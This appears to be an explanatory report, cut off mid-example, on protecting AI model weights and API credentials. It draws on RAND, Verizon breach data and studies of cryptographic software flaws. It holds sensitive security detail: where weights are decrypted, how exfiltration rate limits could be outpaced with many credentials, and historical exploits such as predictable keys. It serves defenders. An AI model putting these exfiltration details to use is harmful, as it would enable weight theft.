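# Where security fails in practice when protecting AI model weights and API credentials

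## How model weights and API credentials are protected, and where protection can fail

An AI model such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a program plus a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training sets. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Most users don't have the file. Instead, their software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), an online service that returns the model's answers. The software presents a credential, such as a password, token or key, to show that it is authorized. AI developers have to protect the weights, and both they and their customers have to protect credentials.

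Encryption protects both model weights and API credentials, and the encryption in common use is very hard to break. Since the early 1990s, security engineers have claimed that attackers rarely try to break it because there are easier ways in. Schneier (1998), a cryptographer whose firm broke commercial products for a living, reported in *Security Pitfalls in Cryptography* that his team defeated some algorithms but could almost always find an attack that bypassed them.

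The claim is usually that the mathematics rarely breaks and that protection fails because people create, store, share or revoke keys and passwords badly. If ordinary software bugs caused most of the damage, the first part would be true and the second false.

### The weights and their copies

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables of weights, layer after layer, and turns the result back into text. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The American research organisation RAND (2024) assumed in its study of protecting weights from theft that leading models reach terabytes and will keep growing.

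The file is worth stealing because a thief can run the model without paying to train it. The same RAND study cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Apart from computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, the layout into which the numbers fit, and RAND thought an attacker might work that out from the structure of the weights.

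An AI company can't keep its model weights in a single secure location, because much of its work requires using them. During training, thousands of chips hold the current weights in memory and save snapshots to storage. Researchers load finished weights to adjust them or run experiments, and staff use the model internally. Inference servers, which answer customers' requests, also need the weights, and some of these servers are in a partner's cloud or on a customer's premises. RAND treats these as five separate environments to protect: training, research, internal use, the public API and on-premises installations.

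RAND warns that a company's network may hold several untracked copies of the weights, for instance where a researcher has moved them to another server to work on them. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group on protecting weights from states, said in her talk *Security* that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

Spreading work over several suppliers adds places from which weights can be stolen. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 reports in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that by November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, was training and running models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA and had partnerships with all three of the largest cloud companies. She concludes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in, which follows because a thief needs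 only one copy and can choose which one to steal.

### Why possession of an API key is enough

An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request. The provider's server finds the account the key belongs to, checks what that account may do, runs the model and bills the account. None of these steps establishes who sent the request. Some providers let customers restrict a key, for example to certain network addresses, but an unrestricted key works for anyone who has a copy.

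To make a digital signature, the owner's computer performs a calculation with a private key and sends only the result, which others can check without seeing the key. Anyone who steals the key can still use it as the owner could. An API key, by contrast, must be sent with every use, and the program that sends it must have it in readable form at that moment.

### The life of a key

The US standards institute NIST publishes the standard guidance on cryptographic keys, *Recommendation for Key Management*. In the draft of its latest revision, Barker and Barker (2025) define key management as the handling of a key from generation through storage, distribution and use to destruction. They compare a key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe gives no protection against an adversary who knows the combination. The guidance covers keys that encrypt or sign. An API key does neither,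 but the same stages apply to it with little change.

The provider's computer generates the key by drawing random bits and writing them as text. Twenty-two random letters and digits can carry 128 bits. The key's security depends on how random those bits are. Schneier found that many products used bad random-number generators, which let an attacker search a much smaller set of likely keys even though the algorithm itself was sound.

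The provider typically shows a new API key to the customer once, so the customer has to store it. A careful customer uses a secrets manager, a service that stores credentials in encrypted form and gives them to approved programs. Putting the key in a plain configuration file is quicker, and pasting it into the program's source code is quicker still. A key in source code is copied wherever the code goes and stays in the project's history after someone deletes the line.

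Now other people and machines need the key. A colleague asks for it in a chat message, the test server gets a copy, and so does a contractor's laptop. Each copy works as well as the original and has its own chance of leaking.

An API key travels over an encrypted connection, so someone intercepting the traffic cannot read it. But the key is readable text at both ends, and a program that logs its requests for debugging may log the key too.

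Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule. The company creates a second key, moves every program to it and then deletes the first. If it does this every 90 days, a thief loses access within 90 days even if no one notices the theft. But any program the company forgot to move stops working when the company deletes the first key, so busy teams have a reason to put rotation off.

To revoke a key, the provider marks it as invalid. The server then refuses every copy, including ones the owner never knew existed. But someone first has to notice the loss and act. Schneier gives the example of a user who waits a few days before reporting a missing smart card, in case it turns up.

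### How developers encrypt a weight file

Keeping the decryption key safe takes more thought than encrypting two terabytes, since storing the key beside the file would defeat the purpose. The usual solution is envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and a second key encrypts the first. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents a version in which the second key, called the master key, is stored in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that performs calculations with the key and never releases it unencrypted. For weights, the procedure is roughly as follows.

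1. The storage system asks the key-management service for a new data key, which is 256 random bits.
2. The service returns the data key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under the master key.
3. The storage system encrypts the weights with the readable data key and then erases it. It stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights.
4. When an inference server needs the model, it sends the encrypted data key back to the service.
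5. The service checks that this server has permission, decrypts the data key inside the hardware module and returns it.
6. The server decrypts the weights into its memory.

In symbols, with weights *W*, data key *D* and master key *M*, the storage system keeps Encrypt(*D*, *W*) and Encrypt(*M*, *D*). The arrangement has a practical advantage. To change the master key, the company re-encrypts the 32 bytes of *D* and leaves the two terabytes alone. (That helps only while *D* itself is still secret. If *D* has leaked, the company must encrypt the whole file again under a new data key, and a thief who already holds the old file can still open it.)

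Someone who steals the disks gets nothing usable. The remaining risk is in step 5, where the key service releases the data key to any caller whose credential shows the right permission. An intruder who controls an approved server, or has copied its credential, can therefore get the data key through a normal request. Envelope encryption replaces the task of guarding a huge file with the smaller task of guarding the right to call the key service.

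Weights need encryption in transit between machines as well as in storage, and RAND recommends both at all five of its security levels. SL1, meant to stop amateurs, includes encryption of at least 128 bits in storage and across untrusted networks. SL2, meant to stop most professional opportunists, raises the strength in storage to 256 bits and puts all keys in a key-management system. SL3, meant to withstand insiders and criminal syndicates, keeps the same encryption strength but limits the weights to fewer storage locations, narrows the software interfaces to them, and requires approval by several people before anyone makes a full copy.

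Weights are hard to protect while a model is running because, in practice, they have to be unencrypted somewhere. The chip needs the real numbers, and ordinary multiplication by encrypted weights produces garbage. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) judged in *Mind the Trust Gap* that existing techniques either worsened the answers or ran several orders of magnitude slower. They were concerned with the privacy of users' messages, which face the same difficulty.

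Confidential computing limits where model weights are exposed in decrypted form. The hardware keeps a protected area of memory encrypted against the rest of the machine and can prove to others which software runs inside. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the developer ships the model encrypted, and a key-release service hands over the model's key only after the machine proves the state of its hardware and software, a step called attestation. The cloud operator can then run the model without being able to read it.

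Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) examines the principles and risks of such systems, and Anthropic names weight security as one of its two main reasons for wanting them. The slowdown may be small, as Biderman and colleagues reported negligible delay on an NVIDIA H100 chip once the model was large enough. However, not all chips support the feature, and elsiejang1 noted that Google's own AI chips did not yet offer it. The weights are also still readable inside the protected area, so NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code, a compromised key-release administrator and physical attack as threats the design does not cover.

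### Guessing a key and copying one

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker trying a trillion per second would need roughly 10^19 years to try them all, several hundred million times the age of the universe. If the key is stored in a configuration file the attacker can open, copying it takes a few seconds.

The figure holds only for keys that really are random. At the same trillion guesses a second, shorter secrets fall quickly:

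| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Eight random letters and digits | 2.2 × 10^14 | under 4 minutes |
| Password with 60 bits of randomness | 1.2 × 10^18 | 13 days |
| Random 128-bit key | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^19 years |
| Random 256-bit key | 1.2 × 10^77 | 4 × 10^57 years |

Eight characters is a common minimum for passwords at RAND's SL1, and RAND's example of a strong password rule at SL2 is 60 bits. Both are stronger in practice than the table suggests, because a login page that blocks an account after ten wrong attempts makes the attacker's guessing speed irrelevant. But if a password protects an encryption key and the attacker has a copy of the encrypted file, nothing limits the number of guesses, so even a 256-bit cipher protects the file no better than the password does.

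The long estimates for breaking a key also assume that guessing is the best available attack. An algorithm fails when someone discovers a mathematical shortcut that beats guessing, and calculations based on key length cannot rule that out. Confidence that no practical shortcut exists rests on decades of failed public attempts by many cryptographers to find one.

That public search depends on a principle set out by Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century linguist who wrote on military ciphers. He held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In Schneier's experience, secret, home-made algorithms were invariably weak, and keeping them secret gave little protection because an analyst could recover one from the finished software in a couple of days. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, if the design is public and sound, an attacker has only the key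 left to steal.

### Five places where protection can fail

RAND sorts the ways of stealing weights into nine categories. Fewer, broader categories are enough to test the old claim, but they must also cover credentials.

| Failure point | What goes wrong | Example with an API key | Example with a weight file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Someone finds a shortcut in the mathematics | An eavesdropper decrypts the connection and reads the key | A thief opens the encrypted file without its data key |
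| Software flaw | Program code contains an error | A bug makes a server send out part of its memory, key included | A bug in the inference software lets an outsider run commands next to the decrypted weights |
| Key handling | Someone makes, stores, shares, replaces or withdraws a key badly | A developer publishes the key along with source code | An engineer leaves the readable data key beside the file |
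| Access control | The system admits the wrong party or grants too much power | A key meant for one small task opens the whole account | Every researcher's account can read the weight store |
| People | An insider abuses access, or an outsider deceives someone | A caller posing as technical support talks an employee into reading out the key | An employee with legitimate access copies the file |

The five categories overlap. A faulty random-number generator is a software error that produces a weak key, so it belongs under both software and key handling. Physical attacks on chips fit none of the five well and are better judged separately. Stretching "key handling" to cover everything except the mathematics would make the old claim true by definition and useless to a defender.

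Real breaches usually involve more than one failure. Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page. The password opens an internal server, where a file holds a cloud key with administrator rights over every storage system in the company. None of these steps involves breaking encryption. People could classify this breach in different ways, so this report lists the way in first (deception), then whatever enlarged the damage (poor key storage and excessive permissions).

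Classifying each incident by how the intruder got in keeps one incident from being counted three times, but it can mislead about remedies. Some employee will eventually fall for a phishing page, and the administrator key may be easier to fix. Under Schneier's design principle of containment, the key to one file should not let an attacker read every file on the drive. If investigators never learned how the intruder got in, the entry point should be recorded as "unknown", even if the later mistakes look obvious.

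### Credentials can be revoked and weights cannot

An API key works only while the provider's server accepts it, so the provider can disable a stolen key everywhere at once. The harm from the theft therefore depends heavily on how long it goes unnoticed and what the key permits in the meantime. Stolen weights work without the developer's servers, so a thief can run them on rented machines for years and the developer cannot disable them. Thiergart points out that the thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release, and the developer loses all control over who uses the model and for what.

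Their size, however, makes weights harder to steal unnoticed than credentials. A 22-character credential fits in a photograph, a chat message or someone's memory, and network monitoring would not detect it leaving. Copying a terabyte of weights is conspicuous, but it takes only about 13 minutes over an unrestricted ten-gigabit connection, so size helps only if the developer limits how fast data can leave. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to do this and to require two people to authorise access to weights. It called the limits preliminary, and expected them over time to become tight enough that even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights undetected.

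RAND suggests capping the total output of a machine that holds weights at under 1 percent of their size per year, and gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example. At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years. RAND also advises planning as if the file were at least ten times smaller, because a thief could copy each weight at lower precision, or take only part of the model, and still have something useful. Stealing a file one-tenth the size would still take about 28 years.

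In another of RAND's examples, approved researchers would each have a quota of one gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. An attacker who controlled every account could extract a terabyte in 20 months, and the reduced version in two. How well a rate limit protects the weights depends partly on how many credentials the attacker has.

The rest of the protection also depends on credentials. A server uses its credential to get the data key from the key service, and an employee uses one to access the systems where the weights are in use. If an intruder uses either credential to copy the weights, revoking it later prevents further copying with that credential but does not recover the stolen copy.

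## Counts of real breaches, from bank fraud in 1993 to today's breach reports

The most direct way to find out how often attackers go around encryption is to count real breaches. For decades hardly anyone outside government could do that, because the biggest users of encryption were states, which kept their failures secret. Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) studied the next biggest user, the banks. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, compared his field with aviation, where investigators publish the causes of a crash and other engineers learn from them. Designers of encryption systems got almost no such feedback.

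### Cash-machine fraud

Cash machines suited the question because they relied on both a cipher and a key. In the most common design, from IBM, the bank encrypted the customer's account number with a published cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and a secret "PIN key". It then turned the start of the result into a four-digit number. In Anderson's worked example, this number is 0224, and the bank adds an offset of 6565, digit by digit, so that the customer can have the PIN 6789. Anyone holding the PIN key could work out the PIN for any account and forge a card to match. A thief could therefore try to break DES, steal the PIN key, or take money in a way that needed neither.

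In 1992 hundreds of British customers sued their banks over "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine debits they said they had not made. The banks replied that their systems could not be at fault. Anderson advised the customers' side. For that work he interviewed former bank employees and criminals, read victims' statements and searched the literature. He also drew on his experience designing encryption equipment for banks in the 1980s.

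The designers of cash-machine security had brought their expertise from the defence sector, and they expected criminals to behave like a government signals agency, attacking the cipher or tampering with messages between the machine and the bank. According to the later journal version of Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, only two of the hundreds of documented failures involved attacks of that kind, and neither, as described there, required breaking a cipher. In one, a telephone engineer in Japan recorded card data and PINs from a phone line. In the other, technicians reprogrammed a communications processor to approve every withdrawal at a machine where their accomplices were waiting.

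The same article names three main causes of phantom withdrawals: program bugs, theft of cards from the post and theft by bank staff. Only theft from the post is clearly a matter of key handling. A bank distributes a credential badly when it posts a card and its PIN to an unlocked pigeonhole, like those Cambridge colleges used for about 4,000 new account holders every October. Bugs are software flaws, and theft by staff is a problem with people. So the oldest evidence for the claim supports its first half, about the mathematics, much better than its second half, about keys.

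Bugs should also be counted separately from thefts, because a debit posted to the wrong account is a mistake with no attacker. Under pressure from the lawsuits, the official estimate of the error rate rose from about 1 in 1.5 million transactions to 1 in 34,000. At three million transactions a day, the higher rate gives about 30,000 wrong debits a year. Anderson guessed 1 in 10,000, or more than 100,000 a year. He had less evidence on theft by staff. He suggested that a bank with 50,000 employees might see two incidents per working day, because banks dismissed about 1 percent of staff a year for disciplinary reasons. But 1 percent of 50,000 is 500 dismissals a year, or about two per working day, so the estimate looks high unless nearly every dismissal involved a stolen card or thieves often stole several.

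Some of his cases do fit the claim about keys exactly. One bank gave away the key to every customer's account despite buying good hardware and following a procedure with several witnesses. It needed to create a "zone key", which protects the other keys that banks exchange, but had no terminal that worked with its security hardware, so a contractor lent it a laptop. Auditors and senior managers carried out the key ceremony on the laptop, which was recording everything that passed through it. The contractor later used the zone key to decrypt the bank's PIN key. He claimed to Anderson's team that he had done it for fun and stolen nothing.

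Others were design errors that left both the cipher and the key intact. A large London bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. Criminals discovered they could change the account number on their own card to someone else's and withdraw that person's money with their own PIN. Another bank wanted its machines to check PINs while disconnected from the central computer, so it issued credit-card PINs whose first and last digits had the same sum as the middle two. Thieves worked out that a disconnected machine would accept any number with that property, such as 4455.

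Some banks also used weak encryption. More than 40 banks in one network encrypted their PINs for five years with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each character by a fixed amount and is very easy to break. None of their auditors or consultants objected. Anderson reports no thefts that exploited this cipher, and he thought such weaknesses had contributed nothing significant to the crime figures because thieves had easier methods.

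His evidence has limits. He worked for one side in a lawsuit, his cases came from people who had complained or confessed, and a figure of "hundreds" can't be broken down by cause. A phantom withdrawal would also have looked the same to a customer whether a codebreaker had worked out the PIN or the bank had a bug. Still, the criminals he interviewed had no reason to hide clever methods, and they mostly described simple ones.

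Anderson concluded that most security failures came from errors of implementation and management, which is a wider category than keys. Schneier's general claim is just as wide. "Practical cryptography is rarely broken through the mathematics," Schneier (1997) wrote in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks*, because other parts of a system are much easier to break. He listed the threat model, design, software, hardware and management among those parts. He also mentioned users who choose bad passwords and give friends their private keys, but his main example of a break was a bug in the Netscape web browser's random-number generator. The essay draws on his experience as a practitioner and contains no count of which easier routes attackers actually take.

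### How Verizon counts breaches

The American telecoms company Verizon has published 19 editions of its annual count of breaches. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 31,000 security incidents between November 2024 and October 2025, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. The cases come from Verizon's own investigators, public disclosures and almost a hundred contributors, such as forensics firms, police forces and cyber insurers. An incident is any event that harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information. Verizon counts it as a breach only if someone unauthorised definitely obtained data.

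Verizon records how each breach began, which it calls the initial access vector. In practice, this is the first action Verizon can determine. These figures exclude breaches that began with an employee's mistake, such as publishing a private file, and breaches in which an insider misused legitimate access, leaving about 20,000 breaches.

| Share of breaches | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
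| Began with an exploited software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Began with stolen credentials | 22% | 13% (16% by the 2025 method) |
| Began with phishing | 16% | 16% |
| Began with pretexting | not listed separately | 6% |
| Involved a third party | 30% | 48% |

Phishing here means sending a deceptive message and waiting for someone to act on it. In pretexting, the attacker talks to the victim directly, for instance by calling and pretending to be the help desk. Together they make up 22 percent of the breaches. The four starting points in the table account for 66 percent, so about a third of the breaches began another way.

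Part of the fall in stolen credentials comes from a change in how Verizon classifies breaches. A caller who tricks an employee into resetting a password and then logs in with it has used both pretexting and a stolen credential, and Verizon now files many such cases under pretexting. Without that change, the share for stolen credentials would have been 16 percent, so reclassification accounts for three points of the nine-point drop, and the other six are a real fall within Verizon's data.

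It is harder to say whether those six points also reflect a change in the world. The 2025 edition had 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, so the sample nearly doubled in a year. Verizon had added contributors and begun collecting more cases in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A gang that exploits one flaw in a widely used product can break into hundreds of companies, and each counts as a separate breach. Verizon gives a sampling error of at most 0.9 percentage points for breaches, but that figure assumes the cases are independent. If a few campaigns supplied a large share of the 31 percent, the true uncertainty is much larger.

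Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported, citing Verizon, that for the first time in 19 years credential theft was no longer the most common initial access vector. Verizon makes a more modest claim in its own text, where it says it has tracked these vectors for "a few years". It had seen the exploitation of flaws growing since 2024, so that rise began before the latest edition.

The order also holds across quite different industries. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) lists exploited flaws first, phishing second and stolen credentials third in each of the following:

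| Industry | Software flaws | Phishing | Stolen credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Healthcare | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Manufacturing | 38% | 13% | 11% |

Finance comes closest to a tie. Anderson studied the same industry, though the attackers now are mostly ransomware gangs and the targets are whole company networks.

### Credentials come first again if every step counts

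Intruders also use stolen credentials after the break-in. For example, someone who enters through a software flaw can use saved passwords to reach the next machine. Verizon's figure for credential abuse is 13 percent when it counts only the initial break-in and 39 percent when it counts any stage, and by the second count credentials rank first again. In a separate count of all the methods used in breaches, 36 percent involved stolen credentials and 32 percent involved an exploited flaw.

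So the same data can support both the claim that attackers mostly use software flaws and the claim that they mostly use stolen credentials. A ranking by entry point is a poor guide to remedies, and Verizon still recommends extra login checks despite the new ranking.

Even 39 percent counts against the strong form of the old claim. If every one of those credentials had leaked because somebody stored or shared it carelessly, bad key handling would still have played a part in only about two-fifths of the breaches, as far as investigators could tell. That assumption is too generous, because some people had kept their credentials properly until a convincing caller got them. The figure may also miss some cases, since investigators surely overlooked some stolen passwords and it excludes breaches that began with an employee's error. I don't expect these gaps to turn a minority into a large majority.

 

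Another of Verizon's findings supports the claim less than it seems to, because credential leaks are common. Of the ransomware victims Verizon examined, 73 percent had a credential leak within the year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before the criminals named them. But small organisations in the same data had a median of seven leaks a year, or one every 52 days if evenly spaced, and large ones had about 20. Most companies would therefore find a recent leak if they looked back 95 days from any date.

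The figure for third parties overlaps with the others in a similar way. Verizon counts a breach as involving a third party if a supplier held the stolen data, if the intruder came in through a supplier's connection or credentials, or if the intruder exploited a flaw in a supplier's product. Companies buy most of their software, so most breaches through software flaws meet the last condition, and much of the jump from 30 to 48 percent may be the rise in exploited flaws counted a second time. Verizon also traces many of the year's well-known cloud incidents to missing login checks, credentials that nobody had rotated and accounts with too much access, which are failures of key handling and access control.

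### Software flaws are the missing cause

The most common starting point for breaches in Verizon's data, exploiting a software flaw, involves neither broken mathematics nor badly handled keys. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a remote-access server doesn't need a weakness in the cipher or anyone's password. A company could generate, store and rotate every key perfectly and still lose its data this way.

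Most of these flaws have nothing to do with encryption. Verizon studied scans of about 12,000 organisations' systems, looking at flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to have targeted. About 89 percent of the organisations had at least one memory safety flaw, which lets a program read or write memory it shouldn't. The next most common categories were access control, the management of resources such as memory and files, the filtering of dangerous input, and file handling. Cryptographic flaws are not in the top five but could rank lower. Studies of vulnerability databases are a better way to count them.

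Many exploited flaws are arguably management failures too. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to a complete fix was 43 days. Among the flaws that attackers exploited almost daily, 80 percent dated from before 2024, so organisations had had plenty of warning. These figures support Anderson's conclusion about poor management, but not the narrower one about keys. Poor management doesn't explain every case either, since Verizon's review of the year cites an analysis in which attackers had used 29 percent of the listed flaws before anyone disclosed them publicly.

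Insiders play a smaller part in recent breaches than early writing on fraud would suggest. Schneier wrote in 1997 that insiders commit most fraud against commerce systems, and Anderson listed staff theft as one of three main causes of bank fraud. In Verizon's 2026 data, outsiders appear in 88 percent of breaches and insiders in 12 percent, and many of those insiders had made a mistake. Bank fraud and theft of company data are different crimes, so this doesn't show that Schneier was wrong about 1997, but his ranking can't be assumed to hold today.

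### Would broken cryptography show up in the count?

Verizon sorts attacks into seven broad categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. None is specific to broken cryptography. Breaking a cipher would presumably count as hacking, which covers any deliberate way around a system's logical defences. The closest specific method Verizon discusses is "brute force", which means guessing passwords.

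The absence of codebreaking from the headline figures is therefore weaker evidence than a measured count of zero would be. A hundred breaches through broken ciphers would be about half a percent of the total, which is less than Verizon's sampling error and too few to appear in a chart of the most common methods. The data do rule out codebreaking as a major cause of the breaches that companies notice and investigate.

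Encryption is still important even though breaches rarely involve breaking it. If a thief steals an encrypted disk and can't read it, Verizon doesn't define that as a breach, so its count leaves out the cases where encryption worked. Attackers may avoid the mathematics because it is the strongest part of the system, and they would return to it if it became weak.

### The breaches nobody sees

Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who contributed an appendix to Verizon's report, says a case enters the data only if the attack succeeds, someone notices it, the record contains enough detail, and the record reaches one of the contributors. Ransomware easily meets these conditions because the criminals announce themselves. It makes up 48 percent of the breaches in the report, and Verizon accepts that it may be overrepresented for this reason.

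Codebreaking by a state would drop out of the count at the second step, because an intelligence agency that records encrypted traffic and decrypts it in its own building leaves nothing in the victim's logs. The agency also has good reason to keep quiet, and Verizon says that classified breaches are less likely to reach it. Anderson cites the historian David Kahn's example of Norway, which fell quickly in the Second World War largely because the Germans had solved the British navy's codes. A count of breaches based on the navy's own reports would presumably have omitted this. State-affiliated attackers appear in close to 15 percent of Verizon's breaches, but that figure covers only operations that somebody detected.

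Even when a victim notices a breach, the investigator may not see how it began. Some ransomware gangs buy access from brokers, who sell an ordinary account for around $700 and an administrator's for about $1,300. The investigator sees a valid login, but the broker may have obtained the password months earlier through phishing, malware on an employee's computer or a software flaw. Verizon says the origin of stolen credentials is often unknown, at least in simple attacks on web applications. Some of the 13 percent attributed to stolen credentials must therefore have started another way.

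Thefts of API keys are also hard to classify. If a thief uses a stolen key only to run an AI model at the owner's expense, no customer data leaks, so the case counts as a breach only if the investigator treats the key itself as stolen data. Breach counts leave out leaked keys that nobody uses, although scans of public code can find them.

The main difficulty in applying Verizon's figures to model weights is that the typical victim is not an AI developer. Most attackers in the data want money and can move on to an easier company, but a state that wants one particular set of weights cannot, and it can use methods that would not be worthwhile for a ransomware gang. The figures also end in October 2025, before the advances of early 2026 in using AI to find and exploit software flaws. Verizon expected those advances to lead to a large number of new patches.

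## Studies of cryptographic software and badly generated keys

A reported flaw in a widely used product, cryptographic or otherwise, gets a number in a list called CVE, and the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a severity score and a label for the type of error. *Cryptographic Keywords in NVD* (2024) notes that cryptographic errors are less frequent in the database than several ordinary ones, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. A record shows only that a product had a flaw, so studies of these records measure how software fails but not how much thieves gain from the flaws.

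### What goes wrong in cryptographic code

Most programmers don't write their own encryption. Their program (the application) calls a cryptographic library, a shared package of code written by specialists, and tells it what to encrypt and with which key. In *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (2014), Lazar, Chen and colleagues at MIT studied whether the library or the application is usually at fault when encryption fails. They took 337 flaws labelled "Cryptographic Issues" between January 2011 and May 2014. They excluded 68, mostly flaws that could crash a program without exposing anything, and sorted the other 269 by hand.

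Libraries accounted for 46 of the 269 flaws (17 percent) and applications for 223 (83 percent). Adding up the team's detailed categories gives this breakdown by type of mistake:

| Mistake | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No encryption where there should have been some | 79 | 29% |
| Failure to check a certificate or signature properly | 74 | 28% |
| Weak or obsolete cipher | 37 | 14% |
| Bad random numbers or weak keys | 33 | 12% |
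| Key written into the program | 26 | 10% |
| Leaks through side effects such as timing | 15 | 6% |
| Errors in the encryption code itself | 5 | 2% |

In the 79 cases that make up the largest group, the application sent, stored or logged readable data, so cryptography was hardly involved. Libraries account for 46 of the other 190 flaws, or 24 percent, and applications are still responsible for the rest.

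The second group matters for API keys. A program that connects to a server should check the server's certificate, which ties the server's name to its public key. In 42 cases the application skipped this check or did it badly. Such a program encrypts its traffic correctly but may be sending it, including the API key, to an impostor. Most of the other 32 cases were also in applications, but the best known was in Apple's own library. A programmer had apparently duplicated one line by accident, which made iPhones and Macs accept invalid signatures for more than a year.

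The 37 weak ciphers come closest to a failure of mathematics. These products used methods such as DES, MD5 and RC4, which cryptographers already knew to be weak. By 2014 anyone could crack a DES key within a day for under $100. Better methods were freely available, so the mistake was choosing or keeping the old ones. But these cases also show that a broken algorithm can do damage long after the break is discovered, because products go on using it.

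The MIT sample excludes Heartbleed, the most famous flaw of the period, because the NVD had labelled it a memory error. Heartbleed became public in April 2014 and let outsiders read the private memory of servers that used the OpenSSL library. Up to 66 percent of websites were vulnerable.

*You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) counted flaws of every kind in eight cryptographic libraries written in C or C++. It covered 312 flaws published from 2010 to 2020, about half of them in OpenSSL. Of the flaws with a usable label, 27.2 percent were cryptographic and 37.2 percent were memory errors. Only 11 of the 99 flaws rated high or critical under the newer of two rating systems were cryptographic.

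A memory error can do more harm than a cryptographic one because it may let an attacker read whatever the server holds in memory. With Heartbleed, that could include a private key that its owner had generated and stored properly.

*Cryptography in the Wild* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2024), a later study by the same team, covered all widely used libraries. It attributed 48.4 percent of the flaws in C and C++ libraries wholly or partly to memory errors. Across all languages, 27.5 percent of flaws were errors in cryptographic design or implementation, and another 19.4 percent let secrets leak through side effects, for instance when a calculation takes slightly longer for some keys than for others.

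Both teams relied on the NVD's labels, which can hide the cause of a flaw. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) gives the example of a product that encrypted data with AES-GCM, a standard method that needs a different number, called a nonce, for each message encrypted with the same key. The product chose nonces at random, so some could repeat, and a repeat can let an attacker forge messages. The NVD filed the flaw under exposure of sensitive information, so a count of cryptographic errors by label would miss it.

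Library developers also differ in how many flaws they report. After Heartbleed, two groups made their own slimmed-down copies of OpenSSL, called LibreSSL and BoringSSL. Blessing and colleagues counted 59 flaws still undiscovered in the code at that point, of which 44 remained in LibreSSL and 35 in BoringSSL. The NVD listed six for LibreSSL and one for BoringSSL. The shares in these studies are therefore more trustworthy than the totals, but neither should be treated as precise.

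A researcher at Semgrep, which sells code-checking tools, described a similar pattern in cryptographic advisories in 2026: "the math was intact and the code had simply skipped a check."

*Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system for finding such errors. The system gives the same certificate or login token to many libraries. If one library accepts what the others reject, an AI agent investigates the difference, and another agent examines applications that rely on that library. Across 47 libraries, the team found two severe flaws in wolfSSL, which its maintainers confirmed and fixed within hours. The team also found more than 100 suspected flaws in applications, which are still under investigation.

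The team's standard example is a library called node-jose, which in 2018 accepted tokens signed with keys contained in the tokens themselves. An attacker could generate a strong key, sign a false token with it and enclose the key, even though nobody had made, stored or shared a key badly. The system can't detect flaws in the mathematics, however, so we can't judge from its results how rare those are.

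### How a key becomes guessable

A computer gets its randomness from events that are hard to predict, such as the exact timing of keystrokes or network traffic. It combines these into a starting value called a seed, which a random-number generator expands into as many random-looking bits as a program needs. The same seed always gives the same bits and hence the same key, so a thousand possible seeds can produce at most a thousand different keys, even if each key is 256 bits long.

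Lazar and colleagues found three common mistakes. Some programmers used generators meant for games or simulations, whose output an attacker can predict. Others chose a predictable seed, such as the current time. An attacker who knows that the seed was the time in seconds, and knows the day the program made the key, has 86,400 keys to try. The third mistake was starting several copies of a program from the same seed, so that anyone who knew one copy's random numbers could predict another's.

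The worst known case came from a random number generator that worked correctly but received almost no randomness. In 2006 a maintainer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed code from OpenSSL to silence warnings from a tool that checks how programs use memory. The code triggered the warnings because it read unused memory as an extra source of randomness, but it also mixed in the proper randomness. Almost all that remained was the process number, which Linux gives to each running program and which had at most 32,768 values.

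The fault left only about 32,768 possible keys for a given type and size of key on a given kind of computer. At a tenth of a second per key, an attacker could generate them all in under an hour and then try each one. According to lecture slides from the University of Washington (2017), the fault went undetected for two years and left thousands of users and servers with vulnerable keys, including users of Ubuntu, which is based on Debian.

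Each key worked normally and looked random, so people could find the weakness only by comparing many keys or reading the code. Owners had to install the corrected software and also replace every key they had made with the faulty version.

### Two RSA keys that share a prime

Too little randomness can expose a key in RSA, a widely used public-key method, even if nobody can list the possible keys. An RSA public key contains a number *N*, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the private key. Finding 1,024-bit primes from *N* alone is far beyond any publicly known method on existing computers, but an attacker doesn't have to do that if two keys have one prime in common.

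Suppose that two servers have these keys:

- Server A: 101 × 113 = 11,413
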